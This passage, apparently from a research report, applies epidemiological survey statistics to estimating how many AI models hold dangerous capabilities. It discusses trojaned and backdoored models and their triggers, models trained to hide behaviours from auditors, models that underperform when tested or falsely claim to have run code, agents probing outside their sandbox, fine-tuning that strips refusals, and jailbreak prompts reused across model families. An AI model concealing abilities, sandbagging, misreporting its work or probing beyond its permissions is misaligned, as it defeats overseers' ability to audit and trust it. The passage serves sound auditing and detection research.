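IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, paid for a much larger set of reference models through its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that somebody has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a red shape in a picture or a certain phrase. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produced 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans.

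Research groups built detectors using some of these models. NIST then ran the detectors on a second set of models the groups had never seen, using machines without internet access, so nobody could inspect the models by hand or pass the answers back. For many rounds, NIST also kept a third set to check whether groups had tuned their detectors to the second set by submitting repeatedly. A survey's test would need the same kind of blind scoring.

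However, the programme's main score, ROC-AUC, can't be used directly in the Rogan–Gladen formula. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen model with a trojan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. To correct a survey, the team needs the detector's sensitivity and specificity at one fixed cut-off, and two detectors with the same ROC-AUC can differ in both.

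The clean models were not certain negatives either. False positives were a problem throughout the programme, sometimes because a clean model made many mistakes. Other clean models had learned misleading shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit much like a trojan. Whether a detector is wrong to flag such a model depends on how the trait is defined.

NIST's team tried to make the distinction clearer by building models that were accurate and hard to mislead, and by leaving out those that fell short. This made the labels more trustworthy but the reference models less like published models, which nobody selects this way. Most of the models were also older kinds of AI. By the report's counts, only 194 of the 19,264 models (1%) were large language models, and the largest had 9 billion parameters.

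### When reference models are easier to catch

A test's sensitivity depends on the cases it is used on, because some are easier to detect than others. *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) gives the example of looking for parasites in stool under a microscope. People with severe infections have more parasites, so the examination is more likely to find one. Spectrum bias occurs when researchers measure sensitivity on a different mix of cases from the one in the population, for example by checking an antibody test only on hospital patients.

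The overall sensitivity is an average over the kinds of case,

Se = Σ sₖ × Seₖ

where sₖ is the share of true cases that are of kind k and Seₖ is the test's sensitivity for that kind. Suppose a test catches 90% of the capable models that show their ability readily and 30% of those that don't. If 80% of the reference models are of the easy kind, the measured sensitivity is 78%. If only 20% of the capable models in the population are, the true figure is 42%, and the survey will report little more than half of the true prevalence.

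TrojAI measured an effect of this kind. In one round of language models, NIST included a trojan only if its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Four detectors scored perfectly on that round's test models. When researchers later ran them on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. But in an earlier round, with models that answer questions about a text, the median detector's score fell by less than 0.05 on the same scale. A perfect score on strong examples is therefore little evidence of how well a detector will do on weak ones, and it is hard to predict how much the score will drop without testing some.

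Models with planted behaviours can also be easy to catch because of how researchers planted them. Some of TrojAI's early text triggers were fixed phrases, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a trained model given the first word would complete the phrase, revealing the trigger. Trojans added by fine-tuning a public model were also easier to find, because a detector could compare the model's weights with those of the original. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may have changed a small, recognisable part of each AuditBench model, while behaviours that arise naturally may be more diffuse.

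Testing on AuditBench could also overestimate the share of capable models that the test misses. Most public models weren't trained to conceal anything, so one with an unnoticed ability might show it as soon as somebody asks properly. The AuditBench models that are best at concealment could be harder to catch than almost any model on Hugging Face. The only way to find out is to try the test on models whose unnoticed abilities arose naturally, and few such examples are available.

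Kane and colleagues did try a new method on natural examples. They retrain a model on demonstrations of a suspected behaviour but let the training change only a small share p of the adjustable numbers, usually between 3 and 25%. They then calculate

R = (score after changing a share p) / (score after changing all of them)

where the score measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour should need less change to show it openly, so its R should be higher. The idea is close to that of excess description length, which separates abilities a model already has from new ones by how much it must learn.

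Kane and colleagues tested five pairs of purpose-built models, each consisting of one model with a hidden behaviour and one without it. Ten ways of prompting failed to distinguish the two, while limited retraining separated them in all five pairs. They also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a public model that sometimes falsely claims to have run computer code. Training 5% of the adjustable numbers gave an R of 0.64 for that behaviour. R was 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an earlier large search had not found in the model. The method also separated Gemma3-27b-it, which expresses apparent distress in long conversations, from two models that don't.

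Two natural cases are too few to estimate the test's sensitivity, and the negatives are only models or behaviours the researchers believed to be clean. Kane and colleagues also say they haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The method detects tendencies in models already able to show them, so it would need separate testing on capabilities. Still, it succeeded where prompting failed, and a test that makes different mistakes from existing ones is valuable.

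### Estimating error rates without known positives

Epidemiologists often have no perfect test to compare a new one with. In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter published a way to estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests without knowing who is infected. Researchers give both tests to everyone in samples from two populations with different prevalences.

There are six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test, and the prevalence in each population. In a population with prevalence π, the expected shares with each pattern of results are

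both positive: π·Se₁·Se₂ + (1 − π)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)

only the first positive: π·Se₁(1 − Se₂) + (1 − π)(1 − Sp₁)Sp₂

only the second positive: π(1 − Se₁)Se₂ + (1 − π)Sp₁(1 − Sp₂)

The share with two negative results is whatever remains, so it adds no information. Each population therefore gives three independent proportions, and two populations give six, just enough to solve for six unknowns.

The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. It also assumes that the tests make mistakes independently, so that if one test misses a capable model, the other is no more likely than usual to miss it. A survey team could use large and small models as its two populations, but a test may well work better on one group than the other. That would violate the first assumption, though the second is a greater problem.

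UC Davis' *Diagnostic Test Se and Sp Estimation*, a collection of worked examples, shows what happens when the tests' errors aren't independent. Researchers tested 1,000 sows for the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* with blood tests and by trying to grow the parasite from the pigs' heart muscle in mice and cats. Judged against the animal experiments, one blood test had a sensitivity of 82.9% and a specificity of 90.2%. The Hui–Walter method gave the same figures when it combined that blood test with the animal experiments. When it combined the blood test with a second blood test instead, it estimated the first test's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 97.3%. The two blood tests tended to make the same mistakes, so their agreement made the first test look more accurate than it was.

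The same error could hide a large share of capable models. Suppose two tests never give a false positive, both miss the same half of all capable models, and each independently catches 80% of the other half. Each test's true sensitivity is then 40%. The expected results in two groups of 1,000 models are as follows.

| Group | Truly capable | Both tests flag | Only the first flags | Only the second flags | Neither flags |
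|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 32 | 8 | 8 | 952 |
| B | 300 | 96 | 24 | 24 | 856 |

In each group, the first test flags 80% of the models that the second one flags (32 of 40, and 96 of 120). The Hui–Walter method would therefore estimate a sensitivity of 80% for both tests and prevalences of 5% and 15%, half the true values. These wrong estimates fit the data perfectly, so the team could not detect the error from the results, and testing more models would not help.

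AuditBench suggests this worry is realistic. Its tools work in very different ways, yet all of them did poorly on the models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment. Their failures overlapped only partly, however. With ordinary conversation, the agent identified models that put animal welfare first in 60 of 64 runs and models that defer to users' mistakes in 17. When it could also read records of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program, it identified them in 37 and 41 runs, respectively. A model may also underperform when tested, and auditors do not reliably notice.

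Statisticians can allow for shared mistakes by adding a term to the equations. Dendukuri and Joseph write the chance that both tests catch a true case as Se₁ × Se₂ + c, where c measures how much the tests tend to succeed or fail together. In the example above, both tests catch 32% of the capable models, whereas independent tests with a sensitivity of 40% would both catch 16%, so c is 0.16. But adding c and a similar term for false positives brings the number of unknowns to eight, and there are still only six proportions to estimate them from.

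When a study has too many unknowns, its estimate depends on the researchers' assumptions, however much data they collect. Dendukuri and Joseph examined results for 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada, of whom 25% tested positive for a parasitic worm in a stool examination and 77% in a blood test. With only two tests and one population, the results were compatible with a prevalence of 25%, 77% or 100% unless the researchers made assumptions about the tests' accuracy. They used experts' opinions about the tests to decide which answers were more plausible.

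Test results may add little to an estimate of a test's sensitivity, as UC Davis's pig data show. One analysis allows for the two blood tests to make mistakes on the same pigs, and starts from a range of plausible values for the first test's sensitivity, with a mean of 80.8%. Adding the results from 999 pigs left the mean at 80.8% and barely narrowed the range, so the final estimate was close to the truth because the starting assumption was.

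More tests can help. With a single population, the standard methods that allow for tests making the same mistakes need at least four tests. But if half the capable models evaded all four, their results would be indistinguishable from those of incapable models, and the estimate would still be half the true prevalence. Tests that work differently, such as prompting and limited retraining, are therefore more useful than several versions of the same approach.

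### How far sensitivity can be bounded

An early theoretical treatment of missed capabilities is Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place dangers on a single scale of severity, y, and let r(y) be the rate at which a set of tests detects danger at each level. If a model's true level is Y, the chance that the tests detect danger at or above some lower threshold y* is

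1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral taken from y* to Y

Suppose the true level is 10 and the threshold is 8. If r is 0.5 everywhere between 8 and 10, the tests have a 63% chance of revealing that the AI model is past the threshold. If r is 0.1, the chance is 18%. The highest level detected is a lower bound on the true one, because the mathematical model includes the assumption that tests never overstate the danger.

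Bova and colleagues did not measure r, and noted that measuring it accurately would usually be hard. Since then, Sheshadri and colleagues have measured detection rates for planted behaviours, Reese and colleagues have published TrojAI's results for trojans, and Kane and colleagues have tested a few natural behaviours. None of these studies measured how often a test misses a dangerous capability.

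Even when a test's sensitivity is unknown, a survey can set some limits. If specialists confirm 8 capable models among 400, at least 2% of the sample is capable. Capable models that the test missed but another method found limit how high its sensitivity can be. If other methods find ten capable models and the test had flagged six of them, its sensitivity is probably no more than about 60%, apart from sampling error, because some capable models may have evaded every method. The data set almost no lower limit on sensitivity. If all the other 392 models were capable, the test would have caught 8 of 400, so the results alone can't rule out a sensitivity of 2%.

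A useful floor requires a limit on what counts as capable, such as the elicitation budget B, which fixes the methods and effort a tester may use. A team can find out whether a model is capable under B by using the whole budget on it. This is too much work to do for every model, but the team could do it for a random subset of those that a less intensive test had cleared.

Suppose the team applies the full budget to 98 of the 392 cleared models and finds that two are capable. Since the team examined a quarter of the cleared models, the cheap test probably missed about eight in all. It caught 8 of roughly 16 capable models, so its sensitivity is about 50% and the prevalence in the sample is about 4%. These estimates are very uncertain because they rest on only two missed models. The true number missed could be from 2 to about 26, which puts the sensitivity between 24 and 80%. The range is wider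 for the whole population if the test tends to miss related models together.

This approach avoids spectrum bias because it measures sensitivity on natural models, but it covers only methods within B. Built reference models can then serve the narrower purpose of checking the budget itself. If the full budget often fails to uncover a harmless skill that researchers planted and hid, it is probably too weak to represent what a determined user could do.

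## When dependence between models distorts the estimate

Many AI models belong to families, each made up of a base model and everything that people derive from it by fine-tuning, merging (combining the weights of several models) or compression. If one member has a dangerous capability, others probably have it too. This dependence seems to undermine the fourth premise of a serosurvey, that the surveyor can compute the sampling error.

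Infections also cluster, because people catch viruses from those they live with. Spain's survey tested whole households in selected census tracts, and analysts could still calculate its margin of error. So dependence alone doesn't invalidate the comparison. It causes problems when a team samples by family instead of drawing individual models, when it applies the result to models not yet built, or when its test makes the same mistake on related models.

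### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike members of the same group are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). Suppose a team picks some families at random and tests m models from each. If a single result has variance v, the sum of the m results from one family has variance

m·v + m(m − 1)·ρ·v

The second term comes from the pairs of relatives, and it would be zero if they were no more alike than strangers. Dividing the whole expression by m·v gives the design effect, the factor by which a sampling design changes the variance of an estimate, compared with a simple random sample of the same size:

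design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of independent models that would provide as much information as the sample. It equals the number of models tested divided by the design effect. If ρ is 0.5 and the team tests 20 models from each of 50 families, the design effect is 10.5, so the 1,000 models provide about as much information as 95 independent ones.

Testing more members of the same families soon adds little. As m grows, each family's contribution, m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), approaches 1/ρ. With ρ at 0.5, a family counts for at most two independent models, even if the team tests thousands of its members.

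Spain's survey shows that a sizeable design effect is tolerable. The finger-prick test gave an interval of 4.7 to 5.4%, about twice as wide as the square-root formula gives for 61,075 people, which implies a design effect of roughly four. Unequal weights probably account for some of that. The survey was still as precise as an independent sample of about 15,000 people, which was plenty for a national estimate.

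### Ten families, sampled in four ways

Suppose a list contains 1,000 models in ten families of 100. Every member of one family has a dangerous capability and no other model does, so prevalence is 10% and ρ is about 1. The team can test 100 models, and we assume for now that its test makes no mistakes.

| How the team chooses 100 models | Estimates it could get | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole list | Usually 5 to 15% | 2.8 points |
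| 10 at random from each family | Always 10% | 0 |
| 20 at random from each of five random families | 0% or 20% | 10 points |
| Every member of one random family | 0% or 100% | 30 points |

The simple random sample gives the same standard error however closely the models are related. The list contains 100 capable models, and the sample will include about ten of them whether they all descend from one ancestor or have nothing in common. The square-root formula gives a standard error of 3.0 points, which falls to 2.8 because the team tests a tenth of the list without repeats. The formula requires a random draw, which the team controls, but doesn't require the models to be unrelated.

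Testing every model in a single family gives a poor estimate because only the family is chosen at random. With 100 models (m = 100) and perfect correlation between them (ρ = 1), the design effect is 100 and the effective sample size is 1. Few teams would knowingly do this, but some might come close to it to save money, since prompts and training scripts that work on one model can often be reused on others in its family.

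Correlation within families makes the estimate less precise if the team samples only a few families, but more precise if it takes ten models from every family. Statisticians call the second method stratified sampling. When the families are large and equal in size, and the team takes the same number from each, the variance is about (1 − ρ) times that of a simple random sample. With ρ at 0.7, the standard error falls by about 45%.

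### Models that nobody has built yet

A government might want to know how common the capability will be among next year's models. Some of those will be new versions of families already on the list, and the survey provides a good deal of evidence about them. Others will belong to new families, for which the survey is much weaker evidence because the 1,000 existing models come from only ten families, one of which has the capability.

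One positive family in ten gives a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 45%. Testing all 1,000 models would give the exact prevalence on the list but leave this interval unchanged, because there would still be only ten families. The interval also applies to new families only if they resemble the old ones. New base models are usually more capable than their predecessors, so the share of new families that test positive could well be higher than the interval indicates.

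Before calculating a margin of error, an analyst has to decide which of these questions the survey is meant to answer. The simple random sample of 100 contains about ten models from each family. Treating the families as clusters would give a design effect of 10 and a standard error of 9.5 points. That is more than three times the correct figure for estimating the share of capable models on the list, but about right for estimating how often new families turn out to be capable.

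A recent study of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) illustrates the difference. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) followed 200 agents built on nine models through 18 tasks each, as epidemiologists follow a group of patients. In 36% of cases the agent "probed" at least once, for example by opening something outside its assigned folder or attempting an action that the system blocked.

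Jiang and Colditz found that the odds of probing were roughly twice as high after an agent showed curiosity, meaning that it opened files it didn't need (odds ratio 1.96, interval 1.08 to 3.55). Their analysis adjusted for the underlying model and allowed for correlation between tasks done by the same agent. This is adequate for a question about these 200 agents, but not for estimating how common probing is among agents built on other models. If agents sharing a model had a correlation of 0.5, the 200 agents would provide only about as much information for that estimate as 17 independent ones.

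A correlation near 0.5 is plausible, judging by the companion study of 106 agents on the same nine models. About 30% of answers were wrong or missing, so if two agents' results were independent, we would expect exactly one of them to be right 42% of the time. For agents with the same model and the same task, this happened 19% of the time, which implies a correlation of about 0.55. Some of that correlation comes from the tasks, since most agents fail a hard task whatever model they use.

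### Mistakes that relatives share

A simple random sample protects the team from clustered capabilities but not from clustered test errors. The earlier list had 100 capable models in one family. Suppose the test catches 60% of capable models on average and never gives a false positive. The team tests all 1,000 models and divides the share flagged by 0.60.

Suppose a team tests all 1,000 models on a list, and the 100 that have a dangerous capability belong to one family. The test detects 60% of capable models on average and has no false positives. If it misses capable models independently, it will flag about 60 of the 100, and the corrected estimate will be close to the true 10%, with a standard error of 0.8 points. But if it detects every capable model in 60% of families and none in the rest, it will flag either all 100, giving an estimate of 16.7%, or none, giving zero. The standard error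 is then 8.2 points, even though the team tested every model on the list. Testing more models from the same family would not reduce this error, because the test would either detect all the capable ones or miss them all.

The same problem affects the reference models used to measure the test's error rates. In the earlier example, where the test flagged 20 of 400 sampled models, the corrected prevalence was 3.5%, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. That calculation treated the 100 incapable reference models as independent. If they came from five families of 20, and false positives had a correlation of 0.3 within each family, they would provide about as much information as 15 independent models, and the standard error would rise to 7.7 points. Estimates of sensitivity from the 56 main AuditBench models could have the same weakness, because those models all started from one version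 of Llama.

AI judges are one likely source of shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for grading others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. In some cases it overrated models from its own company the most. It also underrated models more accurate than itself by marking their correct answers wrong. A survey that relied on one judge could therefore overcount capable models among those from the judge's company and undercount them among the strongest models on the list.

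Training models from different families in the same way can also give them a shared source of error. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small open models on five harmless datasets. Two of the datasets called for a single letter or a yes or no, and some models trained on them began to answer questions about dangerous topics with similarly short answers. Llama Guard, a model that labels answers as safe or unsafe, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. A survey using Llama Guard might therefore wrongly flag a whole group of models because their training had taught them to answer so briefly.

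Adding more copies of a judge helps little. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' mistakes had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4 independent forecasters. That figure barely changed between five copies and 40, because with five it was already near its ceiling of 1/0.70, or about 1.43. Ten copies trading together were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy.

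This result is easy to misapply to a survey of models because it concerns whether copies make the same mistakes on a set of questions, not how a capability is distributed across a family. Ten related models drawn at random from a list still count as ten when estimating prevalence on that list, even though ten copies of one judge would protect against error little more than one would.

Mixing judges from different families helps somewhat. In Begin and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between different models was 0.40, so ten forecasters were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. But Tieman and Markou (2026) argue in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* that the number of providers or families is a poor guide to whether models will fail together. They instead measured how well two models' answers to the same open-ended prompts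 compress together, which shows how much structure the texts share beyond their length and characters.

Across 38 models, pairs whose answers shared less structure tended to choose the same wrong answers less often on unrelated tests. Panels of five models picked for diversity on this measure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable panels. The improvement is small, so a survey would still need specialists to check a sample of the judges' decisions.

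### How alike related models are

To calculate a design effect, a team needs ρ for the capability it is studying. Existing research measures other kinds of similarity between models, which give only a rough idea of its value.

The largest study, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. It compared their published details, such as licence, language and intended task. Models in the same family had more in common than random pairs did. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent also resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which suggests that people tend to change models in similar ways.

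These similarities are between the models' descriptions, and two models with the same licence and task label may differ greatly in their chemistry knowledge. Some of the similarity may not reflect developers' choices, since about 30% of derived models have documentation that includes a phrase such as "automatically generated".

The study is more directly useful for showing how large families are. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tuned child, and about 120 million pairs of siblings, so the average fine-tuned model with a recorded parent has roughly 1,250 siblings. Even weak similarity between siblings matters in groups of that size. If a team chose parents at random and tested 1,250 children of each, a ρ of 0.01 would give a design effect of 13.5.

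Comparisons of models' answers come closer to measuring capabilities. One such comparison, *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026), found an average distance of 0.20 between differently compressed copies of one model and 0.51 between different models. Compressed copies are therefore much alike but not identical.

More distantly related models resemble each other less. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compares 105 models' answers to prompts such as a request to name a fruit. For 56 of the 93 models with a relative in the study, the model with the most similar answers was a relative, compared with about 43 expected by chance. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between models' results was 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them.

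The last figure shows how much unrelated models have in common. Kim and colleagues found the same in the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard (random choice would give 13%) and 60% of the time on the second (random choice would give 33%). On the first leaderboard, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to the rate of agreement, and sharing an architecture (the model's basic structure) added 7.6.

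Accurate models agreed more on their mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different structures. This further weakens predictions about future models. Ten model families count as ten independent attempts only if their developers work independently. Developers who train similar designs on much the same public text may all succeed or fail at the same capability. In that case, the interval of 0.3% to 45% could be too narrow.

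At the other extreme, even closely related models can behave differently. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, produced 150 fine-tuned checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from two small open models. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the order of the training examples. In the most extreme case, one version of a model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests and another 82%.

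Randomness in the answers accounts for part of that gap. Even so, if a survey set its threshold at 80%, two models with the same parent, data and settings could be classified differently. But the score measures how readily a model complies, and its capabilities may be more stable.

### Whether capabilities survive fine-tuning better than safeguards

There is some direct evidence that they do. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations. Its score on medical exam questions hardly changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to answer questions such as how to make illegal substances. Nothing in the fine-tuning data was meant to teach it those answers, so the information was probably already in the model.

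Image generators show a similar pattern. Developers sometimes suppress a model's ability to produce certain kinds of unsafe images. *SPQR* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can restore such abilities without obvious signs, while the model still produces good ordinary images, so the suppressed abilities had apparently remained in the weights.

One explanation is that refusing depends on a small part of what the weights encode, which training for a new task easily overwrites, while knowledge is spread more widely. Seth and colleagues note that researchers dispute this, because some have found that changes to safety can't be cleanly separated from changes to capability.

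Fine-tuning doesn't always weaken safeguards. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models generally became less safe during the first one or two passes through the training data and then recovered. Both of their larger models ended about as safe as they began, and one smaller model ended safer. Fraser and colleagues, however, found that fine-tuning on outside data weakened safeguards in every case they tested, although the effect was much smaller when they trained a model on its own answers.

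In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) compared 14 published medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. They gave each model harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as to ignore an alarm. Overall, medical training did not significantly improve safety. How well safeguards survive fine-tuning therefore seems to depend on the model and the training data.

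Models can also lose capabilities. When Seth and colleagues tried to restore their medical model's refusals with a crude adjustment to its weights, its medical score fell to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. A different repair method reduced another model's score on school mathematics to zero. Routine fine-tuning is usually less drastic than these repairs, but some published models have undergone changes just as drastic.

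On balance, light fine-tuning seems to preserve knowledge more reliably than it preserves refusals. Seth and colleagues provide the clearest example, but they measured medical knowledge after medical training, when it was least likely to fade. None of these experiments tested whether a dangerous capability survives fine-tuning. A survey team could test this by removing the refusals from a capable base model and a few dozen of its descendants, then giving them all the same tasks.

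### What one test reveals about a model's relatives

If capabilities do pass down a family, a team can learn about many models by testing one. Suppose a share p of all models are capable and any two members of a family have correlation ρ. If a team finds that one member is capable, the chance that another member is capable becomes

p + ρ(1 − p)

and if it finds that the first is not, the chance becomes p(1 − ρ). With p at 2% and ρ at 0.7, a positive result raises the chance for a relative from 2% to 71%, while a negative result lowers it to 0.6%. That could help an agency decide which models to examine next.

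The formula treats all relatives alike, but some are better evidence than others. A capable base model is good evidence that a lightly fine-tuned child is capable too, but an incapable one is weaker evidence that the child is incapable, because somebody may have trained the child on specialised chemistry that the parent wasn't trained on. If capabilities followed the pattern that Laufer and colleagues found in descriptions, a tested sibling would also be a better guide than a tested parent. The team must also test the ancestor with its refusals removed, since an ancestor's refusals are little evidence of whether its descendants will refuse.

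Testers can also use model families to save work in preparing tests. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that prompts designed to defeat a base model's safeguards work better on its fine-tuned versions than prompts designed for unrelated models. A team could develop one good method for each large family and reuse it. But a method that fails on the base model may then fail on all its descendants, and a larger sample can't correct this shared mistake.

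To combine results from many model families, an analyst can use a statistical model that gives each family its own baseline. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of what language models know in different languages, uses this approach and also lets the benefit of a larger model vary by family. It warns that leaving out such terms makes confidence intervals too narrow. In a survey, this method would also let the estimate for a family with only two or three tested members draw on results from the other families.

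### Recovering unrecorded ancestry

A team can use family ties between models only if it knows about them. Hugging Face lets publishers name the model they started from, but Ogawa and colleagues point out that this is optional and that the platform doesn't verify what publishers enter. Closed models often come without this information. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between models from Google and the company Writer, but found that the models agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

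For open models, the weights are the best evidence of which models are related. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model remains much closer to its parent than to other models. Ogawa and colleagues built 25 small family trees, each with seven or nine models, and found that comparing weights recovered every link between parent and child. The comparison didn't show which model in each pair was the parent, but a team doesn't need to know that to sort models into families.

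Their own method, TRACE-Edge, also finds the direction, and it works without access to the weights. It needs only the probability that each model gives to a chosen piece of text. Training on a task raises the probabilities that a model gives to examples of that task, and its descendants inherit the increase. For a possible parent f and child m, the method calculates the average change in log-probability from f to m on each task. It then scores the pair as

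score = largest change − max(second-largest change, size of the most negative change)

A true parent should differ from its child on only one task, so the subtraction should barely change its score. Suppose we train a base model on mathematics to make model A, then train A on translation to make model B. Mathematics training adds 0.5 to the log-probabilities for mathematics, and translation training adds 0.3 to those for translation. The candidates for B's parent then score as follows.

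| Possible parent of B | Change on mathematics | Change on translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Base model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A correctly gets the highest score. With B as the parent of A instead, the change on translation and the score are both −0.3, so the direction is clear. TRACE-Edge scores every possible pair and then picks the tree with the highest total.

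In the experiments, the method found the correct parent 74% of the time when it could use the actual training examples, and 56% of the time when it had only similar ones. Assuming that every model descended directly from the base model would have been right 32% of the time. The tests were easier than real use would be, because Ogawa and colleagues knew every task used in training, had every model's ancestors, and left out merged models, which have more than one parent.

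A method that needs only ordinary answers could cover closed models as well. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, gave 305 models the same 600 prompts. A separate program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers joined each model's lists and compressed them into one short list. Models with similar short lists are likely to be related, and by comparing them the researchers found undocumented relationships.

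Models can give similar answers without sharing an ancestor. A developer can train a new model on another model's answers without using its weights, and two companies may buy the same training data. This hardly matters for a survey, since the aim is to group models that are likely to share capabilities, whether or not they share an ancestor.

If the team samples at random from every group of related models and weights the results correctly, putting some models in the wrong group makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Grouping errors do more harm if the team leaves some models untested and assumes they match a tested relative, because a model linked to the wrong relative can then be counted incorrectly.

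## Zero positives, rare capabilities and models of unequal danger

If a survey tested hundreds of deployed models and found none with the dangerous capability, it would put an upper limit on the capability's prevalence. It would not show that no such model exists, because a small sample can easily miss a rare trait. The limit is useful only if the fifth premise of a serosurvey holds, which is that decisions depend on the share of the population with the trait.

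### What a clean sample shows

If a share π of the models on a list are capable and the test makes no mistakes, the chance that n randomly drawn models are all incapable is (1 − π)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of π at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − π) ≈ −3. When π is small, ln(1 − π) is close to −π, so

π ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out in a 1983 medical paper on studies where nothing had gone wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom claimed to have done series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular accident can rule out a risk above about 3%, but not a risk of 1 or 2%.

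A test that misses some capable models raises the limit. If it detects a share Se of capable models and never gives a false positive, each draw has a chance π × Se of producing a positive, and the limit becomes 3/(n × Se). The table applies this to a sample of 300 models with no positives, drawn from a list as long as the one Laufer and colleagues collected from Hugging Face.

| Share of capable models the test catches | Upper limit on prevalence | Capable models in a list of 1.86 million |
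|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 18,600 |
| Half | 2% | 37,200 |
| One in five | 5% | 93,000 |

A team with no estimate of how many capable models its test misses can't fill in the first column, so it can't state a limit.

Tests can also flag incapable models. A test that clears 99% of incapable models would flag about three in a sample of 300 even if none were capable, and would have only a 5% chance of flagging none. Cameron and Baldock (1998) worked out the exact probabilities for imperfect tests and finite populations in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*. Most earlier surveys had assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both.

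*Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes a method that lets an analyst set a cut-off above zero for the number of positive results. If a test flags 60% of capable models and clears 99% of incapable ones, an analyst who finds six or fewer flags among 300 models can conclude with 95% confidence that prevalence is below 5%. A list with no capable models would produce six or fewer flags about 97% of the time.

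The best guess is lower than the upper limit. If a Bayesian analyst starts by treating every prevalence from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after 300 clean results they would expect a prevalence of about 0.33%, or 6,200 models on the long list. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, halves that figure. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for starting from what is already known, partly because supposedly neutral assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions.

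The same article warns that a deliberately cautious limit can backfire when used in a later calculation. Suppose testers find nothing in 300 models of one kind and nothing in 3,000 of another, giving limits of 1% and 0.1%. An agency that divided its budget in proportion to these limits would spend ten times as much per model on the first kind, only because testers had examined fewer of them.

Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) point out in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that people have also misread the rule as a forecast, taking three as a reasonable upper limit on the number of events in a future study. If all prevalences were equally likely at the start, a second sample of 300 models has about a 6% chance of containing more than three capable ones, slightly more than the 5% that a 95% limit allows.

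### How veterinarians show that a disease is absent

Countries that export livestock often have to show that their herds are free of a disease. The international standard for such claims is the *Terrestrial Animal Health Code* of the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), which accepts that no scientific method can make absence certain. A country must show, with a chosen level of confidence, that the infection, if present at all, affects less than a specified proportion of the population. Epidemiologists call this proportion the design prevalence.

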